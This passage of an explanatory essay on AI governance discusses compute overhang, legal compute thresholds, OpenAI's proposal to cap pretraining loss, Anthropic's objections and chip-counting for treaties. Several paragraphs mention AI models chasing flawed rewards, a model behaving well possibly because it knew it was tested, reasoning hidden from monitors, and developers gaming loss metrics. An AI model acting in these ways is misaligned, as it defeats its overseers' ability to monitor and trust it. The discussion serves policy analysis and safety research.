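| Chips only | 7-fold |
| Neither | none |

At these rates, algorithms improve slightly faster than hardware, so a lot of algorithmic progress would accumulate during a pause that stops large training runs but lets researchers keep experimenting, even if nobody made another chip.

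Without the treaty, though, AI would have covered the same 61-fold increase over those two years, so even in the worst row of the table it ends up no further ahead. People gain two years but lose the chance to adapt to each step as it comes, which Altman valued. That is a good trade if safety researchers can make progress with the models they already have, but not if they mostly learn from newer ones.

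Chip production also depends on demand for AI, as the surge in new capacity after ChatGPT's release showed. If governments banned larger models indefinitely, companies would have less reason to buy chips, and the stock of chips would grow more slowly. A pause with a known end date might not have this effect, since developers would want to be ready when it ended. Companies would still need chips to serve existing models.

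In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for cases in which a technology's progress stopped for a while and then quickly caught up with its old trend. He found no clear example. This is some evidence against a jump after a pause in AI, but it's fairly weak, because few technologies have a main input that keeps getting cheaper while the technology itself isn't advancing.

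Byrnes replies differently in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He calls the case for hurrying influential, but thinks it carries very little weight if a gaming PC can run a human-level system, because a large overhang would then already exist. At his figure of 10^14 FLOP/s per system, the world's AI chips could already run about 300 million of them. If the right algorithm arrived today, the effect would be overwhelming, and waiting five years would make little difference.

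If each system needs 10^17 FLOP/s instead, the same stock of chips could run 300,000 systems today and about 36 million after five more years of growth at the present rate, so delay would make a big difference. Altman's argument is therefore strongest if human-level AI needs a lot of hardware, its algorithm arrives all at once, and chipmakers keep building in the meantime. If the algorithm improves gradually, developers use each improvement as they find it, and only the pause itself can create a surplus of computing power.

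Altman's argument is as much a reason to slow chip production as to speed up algorithms, but OpenAI later expanded its own computing power several times over.

### Laws with a number in them

The compute thresholds now in force determine which developers have extra duties, but they don't limit how much compute developers can use. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above it must publish information about each new model and report safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's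 RAISE Act also uses 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心.

Legislators chose compute because it's a number that a developer knows before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But a fixed number gets out of date in two ways. As budgets grow, more and more models cross it, including some that are far from the frontier. As algorithms improve, a given capability takes less compute and slips underneath. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of g every year, then:

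years until a capability needs a tenth of the compute = ln 10 ÷ ln g

That is 2.1 years at threefold a year, 1.3 years at sixfold and one year at tenfold.

The 10^26 threshold comes from a US executive order of October 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP then would take only about 4 × 10^24 three years later, below both the European and Californian thresholds. A government that wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold. A government that only wants to watch the most advanced models would not have to lower it, and might have to raise it. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold and also single out models below it.

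*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out early on that laws of this kind largely assume more capable AI will come from bigger pretraining runs, when developers were already turning to models that reason at length while in use. A limit on training compute doesn't count the compute used for that reasoning.

### Anthropic's proposal of 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish has called the 10^26 threshold only a starting point. On 4 December 2026, when he and Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had stayed below it, McCandlish said that the threshold alone could miss some quite capable models. According to IT之家, he added that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.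 McCandlish thinks Anthropic's training is unusually efficient, so he expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most developers, which he considers reasonable.

The lower line was part of a framework that also included legal authority to stop risky releases and fines tied to a company's global revenue, according to Constantin's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in late November that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden small companies and independent developers, while large companies could easily absorb the cost. He put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

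Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the second half of this objection by showing that some frontier models were below the proposed line or within a factor of ten of it. The first half depends on how the proposal treats company size. 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026) gives the conditions as 10^25 FLOP, or more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. If any one of these is enough, the proposal could cover a small company solely because of a training run that costs around $14 million at 2024 prices. If the compute line applies only to large developers, as McCandlish's account suggests, Sacks's small companies are exempt.

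Even 10^25 would miss some strong models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

### Limits on loss instead of compute

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should track how well their models predict text before any reinforcement learning. His measure, log-perplexity, is another name for pretraining loss, the L in the scaling laws. Better algorithms can't get around a limit on loss as easily as a limit on compute, because a model that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute is still subject to the limit.

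Under his proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

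OpenAI's models are close to that range. An unreleased OpenAI model from November had a loss of 0.732 on a set of the company's own code, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Cotra and Denain estimate that this loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, up from 0.022 a year before that. At the recent rate, it would enter Pachocki's range about two and a half months after the November model and leave it less than two months later. At the old rate, reaching the range would take a year and a half.

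A shared limit on loss would require companies to measure loss the same way, but so far each uses its own data and its own method of splitting text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.75, and another splits it into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.5. Both predict the passage equally well, with a total loss of 150, but the second appears much closer to any limit on loss per token. Dividing total loss by the number of characters removes this discrepancy, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy. The companies would also have to agree on a common test text that none of them had trained on.

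Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, but he has three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't measure the capability added by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have allowed o3 and stopped the weaker GPT-4.5, whose loss is 0.876. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss gives only a rough lower bound on its capability.

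He also thinks developers could easily make a model's pretraining loss look worse than it should. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or test the model on text formatted differently from its training text. These changes needn't hurt the finished product, and customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. To look worse on a capability index, a company has to either sell a worse model or cheat in a way auditors are more likely to catch. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives. Both could be right, because Kaplan compares loss only with a capability index.

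Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Flaws in how a training environment gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence that larger base models are easier to align, he compares four Claude models that went through post-training together. According to 机器之心, their scores for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

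This is weak support, as Kaplan partly admits. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well because of the test. The comparison is between base models of different sizes, whereas a cap would mainly change the amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts the evidence for this but expects the monitors to improve along with the models.

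*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites another problem raised in Anthropic's reply, that companies waiting at the limit could use the time to find better ways to train. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, made the same point in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. As with chips in the overhang argument, algorithmic progress would keep accumulating, and a rival who stole it could end the pause suddenly.

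Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Each of the main measures has a gap:

| Measure | When the developer knows it | Reflects better algorithms | Reflects reinforcement learning |
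|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | No | Only its cost |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Yes | No |
| Capability score | After training | Yes | Yes |

A capability score is the most informative of these, but it comes last. By the time a model exceeds the limit, it already exists, so the company can use it internally or it could be stolen. The two main problems with loss are that it doesn't reflect post-training and is hard to compare across companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, acknowledges both but still wants every developer to publish it.

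### Counting chips for a treaty

Limits on loss or capability depend on companies giving evaluators access and reporting honestly. Rival governments would find it much harder to trust each other to do this, so many proposals for an international agreement limit compute instead. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track an algorithm that fits on a memory stick. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a handful of companies own most of those chips.

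How well this works depends on how many chips a secret project would have to hide. The figures below are for a 100-day run on H100s at 40% of their top 16-bit speed. The world total is roughly 36 million H100 equivalents.

| Training run | H100s needed | Share of the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 0.8% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 0.08% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 0.008% |
| 6 × 10^22 FLOP (Byrnes) | 17 | less than a millionth |

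A secret project willing to take a year would need only about 8,000 chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to keep the share of chips they lose track of below one in 1,200.

The forum user backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for most agreements of this kind. A proposal called Plan A would make algorithmic progress public, assuming that monitors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit it. If frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP, monitors would need to watch smaller and more numerous clusters than the plan assumed, and publishing the algorithms would help anyone hiding one. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as its designers hoped.

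Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He supposes that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that this year's better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. He also guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If these guesses are right, the largest runs still produce the strongest models, even though models trained with less compute have caught up with last year's.

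A cap on training compute would delay dangerous systems, but only for a limited time. If a dangerous system takes 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP to train today and inspectors can reliably stop any run above 10^26, algorithms would have to become 15 times more efficient to train it under the cap. That would take about two and a half years if efficiency triples each year, or a year and a half if it grows sixfold. It could take longer, because many of the largest algorithmic gains appear only in large runs, which the cap would prevent. A cap on each developer's total compute would slow progress further, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps to limits on capability, and thinks that slowing AI research matters more than restricting individual training runs.

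These measures would not contain the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects. Seventeen H100s fit in a few cabinets, and he notes that people had bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly for gaming PCs. If one such card can run a human-level system, he thinks only something like totalitarian surveillance could control the technology. Even if responsible organisations with giant clusters had far more capable AI, Byrnes doubts they would use it to protect everyone else, as some people hope. He points out that governments have plenty of clever people and powerful institutions but haven't managed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.
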